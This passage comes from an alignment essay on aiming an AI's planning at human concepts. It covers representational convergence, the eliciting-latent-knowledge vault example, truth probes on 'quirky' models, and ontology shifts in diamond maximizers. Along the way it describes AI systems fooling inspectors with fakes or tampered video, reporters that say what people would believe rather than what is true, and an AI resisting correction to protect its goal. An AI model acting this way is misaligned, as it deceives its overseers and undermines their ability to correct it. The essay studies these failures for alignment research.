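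To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. They then gave each pair of networks credit only for similarity above the level that shuffled captions rarely reached. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and asked how closely each score followed the language model's ability:

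| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The pattern of similarities among all the items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape, after lining one network up with the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to which | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that networks are increasingly similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them, even among close neighbours. Similarly, two maps could show the same ten nearest towns for every town but have all the distances different.

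Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied this month that the correction may have removed the trend, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the best score over all layers. They consider it an open question whether networks converge in overall shape. Both groups accept that networks agree about neighbours, which is the weaker kind of agreement.

Researchers also disagree about what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what networks converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. It concludes that models take in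 text in similar ways, largely because they have similar designs, but that this similarity doesn't extend to how they reason.

Gröger and colleagues found that CKA, like some other measures, depends on network size, so the exact numbers may be somewhat unreliable. Even so, two untrained networks can score 0.864 without having learned any concepts, so a high score alone is poor evidence that two trained networks have the same concepts.

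### Is it the world, or the same photographs?

Stakenborg accepts that networks are converging but thinks the hypothesis is wrong about the cause. Vision models train on photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed around human eyes. Language models train on what people chose to write. Both would learn about cars because people photograph cars and write about them, whether or not every intelligent being would need that concept. A model trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might form concepts with no human equivalent.

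Training on everything at once might remove the peculiarities of each dataset, but Stakenborg argues that the combined data would still come from human instruments and human choices about what to record. The resulting concepts may or may not be limited by these human origins. Current experiments can't settle this, because nearly all of them compare systems that learned from human material.

Stakenborg's explanation is good news for search retargeting in the short run. If models share people's concepts because they learned from people, engineers can still find and use those concepts, and she agrees that this is useful for alignment. But the overlap then depends on how developers train their models, and it could weaken as models learn more from simulations or their own experience.

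A reader's comment under her post reports an experiment that supports parts of both positions. The commenter trained the same kind of network to learn which things appear close together in time. When the network could memorise its training text, it reached 97% accuracy, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. When there was too much text to memorise, accuracy was 42.75%, but the network learned concepts that carried over to novels it had not trained on. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that a system under pressure to compress will settle on natural latents. The commenter also says the same method worked on gene data, a result that shared human text can't easily explain. The comment gives too little detail to check these results.

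A better test would use a system that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from its network, including some that appeared to go beyond what human players knew. They then taught the concepts to four top grandmasters using example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions.

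AlphaZero, learning alone, formed some concepts that the best human players had not, which counts against the idea that capable minds all arrive at the same concepts. Teaching could narrow the gap, at least for four of the best players in the world, and in chess, where the players and AlphaZero see the same pieces and follow the same rules. A study like this can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts no grandmaster could learn. It also tested whether people could learn the model's concepts, while search retargeting needs the model to have the person's concept.

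### The same neighbours, a different boundary

A few studies look for matches between individual concepts, not just overall similarity. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern in many vision models. Stakenborg warns that researchers notice the units that match and tend to set aside the ones that don't. One documented unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and such combinations are specific to one model.

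Wentworth answers in *The Plan* that jumbles like this appear when researchers decide in advance that neurons are the natural unit of meaning, because neurons are easy to measure. The real units may be something else. He could be right, but until someone finds the real units, defenders of the hypothesis can use this answer to dismiss a good deal of contrary evidence.

Even if two networks agreed perfectly about neighbours, they could still have different concepts, because a concept also needs a boundary. Suppose both arrange photographs along a line, with living people at positions 1 to 4, shop mannequins at 5 and 6, and coat stands at 9. Their nearest-neighbour score would be a perfect 1. But one network might classify anything below 4.5 as human, and the other anything below 7. A search that used the second network's concept to keep a human in the building would accept a mannequin.

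Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. If something in an animal's brain responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could stand for "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or stand for "horse or cow on a dark night" and be correct each time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for settling such cases, and that a stronger version would have to look at how a system uses its representations in a task.

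An approximate match may be good enough if the error is small everywhere. Wentworth points out in *The Plan* that if a search's objective is always within ε of what people want, the plan it picks will be at most 2ε worse than the best one. With scores out of 100 and errors of at most 1 point, the search could rate a plan worth 88 as 89, and rate the best plan, worth 90, as 89 too. It might then pick the worse plan, but would lose only 2 points. Larger losses come from cases where the match breaks down completely, as with the mannequins. We can learn very little about those cases from an average over ordinary Wikipedia pictures.

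There is also little evidence about the kinds of concept that alignment researchers most want to use as targets. The experiments mostly cover objects, places and colours, and they mostly compare models with each other, not with people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", so comparing vision models with language models can't test such an idea. Wentworth himself is more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that human values are. Planners depend on models that predict the effects of actions, and according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether such models converge.

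## Does the model's concept refer to the thing itself or to what people believe about it?

Anyone who walked up to the shop mannequin would see that it was not a person, but it is harder to check a concept against an object that would fool the engineer too. A planner told to grow trees might put up fakes good enough to pass every inspection. Whether it counted them as trees would depend on whether its concept referred to trees or to whatever people take to be trees. A model that learned from people could have either concept, or both.

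### The argument about trees

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post, argues that training favours the concept of what people take to be trees. In its example, a model predicts what a camera will show next in a place where a person repeatedly judges whether objects are trees, using some procedure, perhaps checking the bark and leaves. Her judgments affect what she does next, so the model will probably form a concept that matches them.

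Her procedure fails if a fake tree is good enough to fool her despite her knowledge of biology. She will then treat it as a tree, and a model that predicts her accurately must predict this. The model's concept of a tree therefore covers the fake as well as the oak next to it.

She means more by "tree" than "whatever I would call a tree", though, because she would take back her verdict if someone showed her the plastic. She could also improve her judgement in ways she approves of, such as by studying a biology textbook. The post's author considers defining "actually a tree" as the verdict she would reach if she kept improving, but notes that the process might never settle, might settle on something wrong, or might take far too long. Even a clear answer would be much less useful for predicting her than the procedure she uses today, so training does little to teach it to the model.

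A search could go wrong by aiming at what people believe about the target instead of the target itself. Suppose a city wants 1,000 trees in a park, and an inspector counts them in winter. If the city plants 1,000 saplings, 60 die and the inspector mistakes 40 bare ones for dead, so she counts 900. If it puts up 1,000 convincing plastic trees, she counts them all. A search aimed at real trees scores the saplings 940 and the plastic trees 0, so it chooses the saplings. A search aimed at the inspector's count scores them 900 and 1,000, so it chooses the plastic trees.

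The author compares this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. People who rate whether something looks like a tree will reward whatever looks like one, and a search aimed at the learned procedure would have the same flaw. This would be a failure of outer alignment, a problem that retargeting leaves unsolved.

The model might also have a concept closer to the real thing. The author pictures a very capable model in which most of the machinery predicts what will happen as well as it can, using whatever concepts suit that job, while another part uses more human concepts to predict people. Real trees grow, drop seeds, and burn differently from plastic ones, so the larger part might have a use for the concept "actually a tree", especially if it is a natural latent. Much of the author's remaining optimism comes from this possibility,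 but the author also expects a model's own concepts to move further from human ones as it becomes more capable.

### A diamond and a camera

If a model has both concepts, engineers need to know which one they have found. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor uses the vault camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. Its planner compares many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

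People can't follow some of these sequences. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor forecast that video correctly, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its internal state.

Christiano and his coauthors want to add a "reporter", a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They could train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. This training could produce either of two reporters.

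A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might store what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of places like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator would search the points for the diamond, then report which of these places it was in. A human simulator would instead take the predicted video and infer what a person watching it would conclude.

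| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Still there | Still there |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes the diamond and fakes the video | The diamond | Gone | Still there |

The reporters give different answers only in the last case, and people can't label it correctly because they would answer "still there" themselves. Both reporters get the same score on every case people can label correctly. If people label a case wrongly, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

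The location of a diamond is not vague, unlike "actually a tree". Christiano and colleagues chose it partly because people understand what it means for a camera to show something false. So the problem remains even when the target is precisely defined.

Researchers have tried to find a training rule that would favour the translator. A human simulator's answers depend only on the video, so one idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would think possible after seeing the video, then answer as if it had happened. Its answers would vary as required but would contain no information about the diamond. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this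 trick is too, so also rewarding simplicity or speed would not help.

An engineer retargeting a search faces the same choice. In every situation the engineer can check, "the diamond is in the vault" and "a person would conclude that the diamond is in the vault" have the same value. Good interpretability tools might help by showing how the model calculates each variable. A variable calculated from predicted positions is more promising than one calculated from the predicted video, which may only track what a person would conclude. This is an advantage over choosing a reporter by its answers alone, although the two calculations may be hard to separate in a real network.

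### Is the real thing easy to point at?

Intuitively, "the actual thing" should be simple to specify. The post's author reports an argument for this from Collin Burns, an AI researcher, about finding the variable for "true" in a model that also has one for "people think it is true". The variable for "true" would match a whole list of correct answers to questions that people cannot yet settle, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unproved claim about prime numbers) is true. The other variables probably wouldn't. If the model had a million candidate variables, and each wrong one had a 50% chance of matching each answer, about 20 answers would be enough to pick out the right one. We don't have the list, but if it exists in principle, the right variable has a short description.

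The author thinks the argument is excellent but doubts that it helps in practice, because something with a short description can take an enormous amount of computation. "The trillionth prime number" is four words, but finding the number takes a lot of calculation. Similarly, a translator that is easy to specify could be very complicated as part of a neural network. If training never required it, the network may not contain it.

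The post illustrates this with a person whose computer simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person may understand exactly what "Is that actually a tree?" means, but would still have to find the tree among the molecules. For similar reasons, the author thinks that stating the target in plain English only moves the problem elsewhere.

### Would it matter in practice?

One commenter under the post suggested that a flawed concept may be good enough if people only want an honest, corrigible system to help them build its successor and don't optimise very hard. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 produces a convincing fake, and that these plans always score best. A planner that considers 100 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. With 10,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with a million it is almost certain. A good planner would find one sooner, because it looks where the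 scores are high.

The author found the suggestion plausible and said that the post was about the limit of really superhuman systems. It was meant to dispute the claim that things will go well just because a superhuman AI has human abstractions somewhere inside it. Retargeting might therefore still work on weaker systems, but people would have to know when a system had become too strong for its target.

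The same commenter asked whether a human society would also drift far from its ideals over time. The author answered that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others, and that the post wasn't mainly about drift. In the park example, the planner orders plastic trees on its first day, before it has changed at all.

Another reply was that the argument applies to models that only predict text, and that developers will eventually train language models in new environments with a person rewarding them as they go. A model that has to cut down a tree to earn approval must learn which things in the world the person's words refer to. Retargeting would then mean finding the mechanism that links words to things and checking that it was robust. The author did not see how this changed the problem, because the person giving the reward can still be fooled, for example by a model that cuts down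 the tree and puts a papier-mâché one in its place.

The author's answer is right about feedback that people give on the spot, but later feedback contains more information. A papier-mâché fake falls apart in the rain, and a person who finds the remains can withdraw their approval. If this happens often enough, training stops rewarding fakes that last a week. It still rewards fakes that last until after the final check, so longer and better checks reduce the gap between what people approve and what they want without closing it.

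### Can researchers find the truth inside a model?

Most of the experiments look for a model's representation of whether a statement is true, not for concepts such as "tree". If engineers could find that representation reliably, it would help with many targets, since they could aim a search at making "there are 1,000 trees in the park" true and not merely believed.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that have learned the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They trained eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob thinks that a region's capital is its most populous city, and when he adds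 two numbers, the first digit of his answer is one too high.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from the model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. As with the two reporters in the vault, a probe that is right about Alice could have learned either of two things, "the correct answer" or "what the model is about to output". These differ only when Bob answers.

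The measure of success was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which closed about 75% of the gap. When the training questions weren't restricted to easy ones, the best method closed 89%.

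Probes on the network's middle layers usually tracked the correct answer regardless of the model's output, while probes on the later layers sometimes tracked Bob's mistake. The same network can therefore represent both the truth and, in later layers, what a particular character will say. An engineer who chose a late layer could pick the wrong representation and see nothing wrong in Alice's data.

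The study also tested an alarm that works without the right answers. The researchers recorded the probe's normal outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual its outputs were on harder ones. The best version scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance, and it was built without any of Bob's questions. An alarm like this might warn engineers that a plan depends on a situation unlike those in which they checked the target.

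These are good results, but the right answers in the experiment were things people already knew. Bob's mistakes came from rules the researchers wrote, and no well-informed person makes those mistakes. So a probe that had learned "what an expert would say" would have done as well as one that had learned "what is true". Mallen and his coauthors explain that it isn't practical to test questions that experts struggle with, because there would be no known correct answers to check the probes against.

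### Probes that need no labels

One way around this would be to find the truth without using any human answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed to do it with a rule of logic. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trained a probe to assign a probability to each version. The probe did well if the two probabilities added up to 1 and weren't both close to a half:

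loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

They hoped that few things in a model other than its knowledge would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could assign p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse to questions with an odd number. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly 0, even though the probe had learned nothing about the truth.

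The researchers tested whether a probe learns something useless in practice, since the proof doesn't show that it will. They randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film reviews that a language model had to classify as positive or negative. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), but many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

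In a more realistic test, which bears directly on the tree argument, the researchers randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In another version, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion of the text, but it explained that she disliked capitalism and so always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns's method predicted her wrong answers on those texts, though they did well on other topics. Two other methods that needed no labels were less affected.

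The researchers caution that the probes in the experiment with stated opinions may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the one at the end of the prompt. In that case, the probes would not have found a representation of what Alice believes.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even with better methods. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a consistency test can't single out the model's own knowledge. The post reaches a similar conclusion about trees. In both cases, the model represents human beliefs because they help it predict people.

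Mallen and colleagues also tested Burns's method on their quirky models. It closed 54% of the gap when they trained it only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they trained it on all the data. This removes much of the method's appeal, because a method that needs no labels should be able to use every question. Probes trained on labels did better, but people can only label questions they can answer.

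### Later experiments

More recent work has mostly tested whether researchers can recover something a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word was in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to work it out from the descriptions. Questioning the model and reading its internal state were both effective ways to find the word. But people have no false beliefs about the secret word, so the experiment could not test whether a method finds the truth or what people believe.

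*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another way to get at what a model knows, which is to train a second persona inside the model that has access to its internal states. If people train the persona on answers they can check, it could learn to report either what the model knows or what people would believe, like the two reporters in the vault example.

*MechELK* (2026) includes a more relevant test. It evaluates a method on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat common misconceptions. On these questions, the true answer differs from what most people say. Farquhar and colleagues had used the same questions on their 70-billion-parameter model and found that the probes did poorly with an ordinary prompt. The probes did better when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. A probe that had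 found the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording. But TruthfulQA only separates popular belief from expert belief, since someone had to know the answers to write the test.

### Which targets does this affect?

The gap affects any target that people can wrongly believe they have achieved, even if the target is not moral or abstract. The insurer's "recovered" is affected because a patient can look well to every doctor and still be ill. The diamond in the vault is affected too, although nothing about it is vague.

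The robot on the grid doesn't have this problem, because its planner works out where the robot is from the map and the robot's moves, without using anyone's opinion. The problem also doesn't arise when the target is about people's judgements. Imitating people is one of the targets on Wentworth's list, and a good imitation of the park inspector should call a convincing plastic tree a tree. Training then favours the concept the engineer wants, which may be part of why Wentworth guessed that human mimicry would be easier to express than human values.

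For the targets it affects, the size of the problem depends on how easily a planner can produce a failure that looks like success and how long the failure stays hidden. If a bridge can't carry traffic, people find out on the first busy morning. A chemical that causes illness after twenty years could pass every check people make before approving it, and a search aimed at "people judge this safe" would not rule it out.

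## Is a simple test objective, such as making diamonds, easier to specify?

Christiano and his coauthors put a diamond in their vault partly because people understand what it means for a diamond to be there. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used diamonds for much the same reason in an older problem, *Diamond maximizer* (2015), which asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if someone ran it on an impossibly large computer. Nobody wants that outcome, but the goal involves no ethics and the computer removes any shortage of computing power, so most of what remains is aiming a system at something definite.

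### A definition that fits in a sentence

Yudkowsky measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. No one has a definition of "what the user means" that is nearly as short or exact.

Short definitions can still be wrong. An early version of Yudkowsky's page required each carbon atom to be bonded to three other carbon atoms, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms in graphite bond to three others, so a program that followed the early version would have made something like graphite instead of diamond.

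The corrected definition also has odd cases. Each molecule of neopentane, a gas, has one carbon atom bonded to four others, so a fifth of its carbon counts as diamond. This hardly matters, because nearly all the atoms in a real diamond count, and a maximizer would have no reason to make neopentane. Lonsdaleite is harder to classify. Its atoms also have four carbon neighbours, but in a different pattern, and mineralogists give it its own name. A maximizer might fill the universe with lonsdaleite if it were slightly easier to make than diamond, and most people would not mind the difference.

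Yudkowsky says any crisp definition of diamond will do if its highest-scoring outcome is something people would recognise as diamond. So the definition can misclassify a few things and still aim a search well. Defining a human as a "featherless biped" would aim a search badly, because the things it misclassifies are easier to produce than people.

### Finding the diamonds in a model

A definition in terms of atoms is useful only if the system's model of the world contains atoms that someone can find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls this the ontology identification problem in its technical research agenda. The problem is how to find a goal's terms in a model of the world that may use a different ontology from the goal.

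Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky started, describes two difficulties in specifying diamonds. People may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because physics may be incomplete. Even if they do, they may not know how the system's model represents diamonds. Interpretability tools might help find that representation, and Wentworth's first step depends on them to do so.

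The theoretical agent AIXI is an extreme example of why the model's form matters. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and relies most on the simple ones that have predicted well. One of these programs may contain a perfect simulation of the room, but it only has to output predicted camera images, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside it. If the programmers instead rewarded pictures of diamonds, AIXI would find a way to show such pictures to its camera.

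Arbital's next attempt restricts the agent to models that people can read. Suppose the programmers know only the physics of 1900. They let the agent consider only universes in which atoms are the basic objects, and write a rule that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then runs experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects.

This agent can't redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, which would be sensible, because it has no way to represent a universe without basic atoms. The simplest explanation it can represent is that an enormous computer, built of basic atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then plan to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation and give no value to diamonds in ours.

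No one would build this agent. A commenter under the Arbital page called the whole problem an artifact of the toy example, because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model. A system that learned what "programmer" or "diamond" refers to could use the same learning process to work out what the word refers to under a new theory. But the commenter still thought that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem.

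Search retargeting falls between these approaches. Nobody has to define diamond in terms of atoms, but the edit does connect the search to one particular structure inside the model, which further learning may change. This could happen without new physics. According to Arbital, a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of.

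*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests a way to locate a thing without knowing how the model stores it, by looking for the reason that certain outputs of the model go together. Its example is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a simple simulated world. ARC thinks the same approach would apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum physics. This may help people find a concept again after the model reorganises itself, if there is still one thing to find.

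### When one concept becomes two

Sometimes one word turns out to cover two minerals. In 1863 the mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and people went on calling both of them jade. Chemists had earlier found that some red stones called rubies were a different mineral, spinel, and jewellers stopped calling those rubies. The way people had used the words before didn't determine either outcome. Someone whose goal was to collect all the world's jade or rubies would have had to decide what the goal now covered.

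The same thing can happen to the target of an edited search. Suppose engineers retarget a model early in training, when it has seen mostly photographs from jewellers' shops. It has one concept for clear, sparkling stones, and the engineers label it "diamond". With more learning, the concept could develop in several directions:

| Object | "Has the crystal structure of diamond" | "Is a sparkling natural stone" | "Looks like a diamond in a ring" |
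|---|---|---|---|
| Clear natural diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond grown in a laboratory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black diamond used in drills | Yes | No | No |
| Cubic zirconia | No | No | Yes |
| Diamond in a video game | No | No | Yes |

All three candidates classify the stones that dominated the early photographs the same way. The edit connected the search to the one concept that existed at the time, so it doesn't determine which successor the search should follow. Part of the old structure might even survive as an average of all three. This problem could arise even if the engineers had a perfect definition of diamond in mind throughout.

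Stopping the model from learning would not avoid this. The commenter who wanted to use retargeting on systems with hand-built search listed edge cases among the open problems, and said they could arise when a system learns something new or when it thinks of an unusual plan that leads to situations its concepts never covered. A frozen model that considered coating every grain of sand in a layer of diamond one atom thick would still have to classify the result.

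For diamonds, today's language models have an advantage over the hypothetical systems of 2015. Their training data includes mineralogy textbooks, which cover isotopes, laboratory diamonds and cubic zirconia, and whether people usually count each as diamond. An engineer who edits such a model late in training avoids many of the splits in the diamond concept that would have caused trouble earlier. Discoveries that people haven't made yet would remain a problem, because no text describes how people would classify them.

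### Carrying a score from the old model to the new one

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to make the decision automatically. He starts with a score U for each state of the old model and looks for a map φ from states of the new model back to states of the old one. The map may be uncertain, sending a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new score is the average:

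U′(new state) = the sum, over all old states, of φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

Most of De Blanc's method is for choosing φ. He also constructs a map in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give about the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold starting from an old state, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ, and picks the maps with the smallest total.

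De Blanc tried this on a robot in a corridor. The robot models the corridor as four squares in a row, its cameras show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program began with random maps between the two models and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched the middle square to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about a half. The new goal gave a score of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which is what most people would want.

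A smaller example shows how the method handles a concept that splits. In a robot's old model, its tray is either "empty" or "diamond", and the robot scores 1 for "diamond". It can fill or clear the tray, and its camera detects either a sparkle or nothing. In a new model, the tray can be empty, diamond or glass. Filling it produces diamond or glass with equal probability, and both sparkle.

The best map sends "empty" to "empty" and both other states to "diamond". The total mismatch is then zero, so glass scores 1, the same as diamond. If the third state is a diamond made of carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon, instead of glass, the numbers don't change and it also scores 1. Most people would accept that score for carbon-13 and reject it for glass. The method can't distinguish the two cases because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on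 the names of their states.

Now give the robot a scratch test. In the old model, scratching changes nothing. In the new one, scratching shatters glass, and the pieces fall through the tray and leave it empty. Glass now looks like "diamond" to the camera and behaves like "empty" under the test. If p is the probability that the map sends glass to "diamond", the part of the mismatch that depends on p is:

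−ln p − ln(1 − p) − 2 ln(1 + p)

The three terms come from the camera, the scratch test and the filling action. The total is smallest where 4p² − p − 1 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.64, and adding more tests of the same kind lowers it further:

| What the robot can do | Score for glass |
|---|---|
| Fill and clear | 1 |
| Fill, clear and one test that destroys glass | 0.64 |
| Fill, clear and two such tests | 0.45 |
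| Fill, clear and three such tests | 0.33 |

Someone who wanted diamonds would give glass a score of 0 once it failed one test. The method instead gives glass partial credit, and the amount depends on how many tests the robot has. If glass cost a tenth as much as diamond, a robot with many trays and a fixed budget would fill them with glass in every row of the table.

De Blanc presents the method as a start and calls it ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, takes too much computation when the models are large, and assumes that the robot's sensors and actions stay the same. The improvement procedure also settled on different maps in different runs. The method is harder still to use for search retargeting because it needs both models as tables of states and probabilities, and a neural network stores information very differently.

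Even a perfect map can carry over only the distinctions that the old score made. If the old model classed stones as small or large and the new one weighs them, the map might send both a 5-carat and a 50-carat diamond to "large" and give them the same score, because the old score did not rank large stones against each other.

### Keeping the concept in use

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) thinks the choice of successor need not be so delicate. He describes how ordinary training might produce an AI that reliably makes diamonds. His account is a plausible story, not an experiment. The AI in it kills everyone, which he allows because the test is only whether the AI ends up pursuing diamonds.

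The AI first learns from images, text and human demonstrations, so it already has a concept of diamond before anyone rewards it. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. "Diamond" is the concept that best separates the rewarded cases from the others, so training connects the AI's decisions to it. The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving increasingly difficult mazes, but each ends near a diamond. The AI learns new concepts along the way, but they don't displace "diamond", because decisions based on it keep earning reward.

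On this account, nobody has to settle what purity or arrangement of atoms counts as diamond, because the AI steers towards typical diamonds. The neopentane case somewhat supports this, since a definition can be vague about borderline cases if the plans a system prefers are far from them. Turner wants the AI to make a lot of diamond, not as much as possible. He thinks a pure maximizer is extremely hard to train and the wrong goal.

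Nate Soares, who worked on MIRI's agenda, replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* that such training would also produce goals about glittering things, cut stones or being near diamonds. He expected these to cause trouble once the AI became smart enough to examine its own motives. Turner agreed that failing to get the right goal was one of the main ways his story could go wrong, but thought fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it. He also argued that an AI whose choices depended mainly on making diamonds would reject any change to itself that led to fewer diamonds.

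That protection works only as well as the concept behind it. An AI that counted cubic zirconia as diamond would resist correction just as firmly, because it would expect to end up with fewer of what it counts as diamonds. Turner lists ontology shifts among his open questions, giving the example of an AI that was trained as a robot and then learns that it runs on a server farm. If it values being near diamonds, it's unclear what "near" would mean for it after that.

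Engineers who retarget a search throughout training and reward progress towards the target would also keep the target's concept in use. The cases they included would determine how much more precise it became. If one stone in 1,000 is an imitation, a model whose concept is "looks like a diamond in a ring" classifies 99.9% of stones correctly, so training would do little to refine the concept. The same model would classify only half the stones correctly if half were imitations. When the concept is about to split, the engineers can choose which candidate replaces it by supplying examples on which the candidates disagree.

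They can do this only for splits that they notice and can judge, so they need a good specification of their own. They have one for diamonds, and a laboratory can check a doubtful stone. Arbital suggests that the system ask its programmers whenever it is unsure, but points out that the difficulty can return, because the system has to find its programmers in its new model and its concept of a programmer may have changed too.

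Engineers could also leave doubtful cases out. A commenter on *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification*, a forum post about systems that extend human concepts to new situations, argued that such systems needn't settle every case. A planner that has to keep a diamond safe can choose plans in which the diamond is clearly still there and avoid those in which it has been taken apart and rebuilt. But if engineers accepted only the objects in the table that all three candidate concepts count as diamonds, only the clear natural diamond would be left, so the AI could mine diamonds but never make one.

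### What success with diamonds would show

Caution also requires a system to recognise which cases are doubtful. One of the post's authors gave the example of a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs are all healthy, but it starves because its mirror-image molecules can't digest ordinary food. An owner who had never heard of this effect would not have marked mirror images as doubtful. Moving or turning the dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. To know that mirroring a dog is different, a system needs to know what people value about dogs.

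*Ontology Identification Problem in Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis by Rao Pärnpuu, argues that ontology identification is a collection of problems that differ in difficulty. In some, the model becomes more detailed, as when physicists replaced atoms with smaller particles. In others, the detail stays the same but the circumstances change what a thing means, as when pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. Diamonds mostly raise problems of detail, while a target such as "be polite" raises both kinds.

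Making diamonds is easier to specify in one important way, because people can say what they want and check whether they got it. But it isn't clearly easier to find the diamond concept in a model or to keep a search aimed at it while the model learns. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people care about. Turner expects human values to be harder, but not fundamentally so.

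Failure with diamonds would therefore be more informative than success. If nobody can keep a search aimed at something with a one-sentence definition, there is little reason to expect better results with a target that nobody can define. Success would show that engineers could find a concept, connect a search to it, and preserve the connection through further learning, which would be a much greater achievement than steering a network around a maze.

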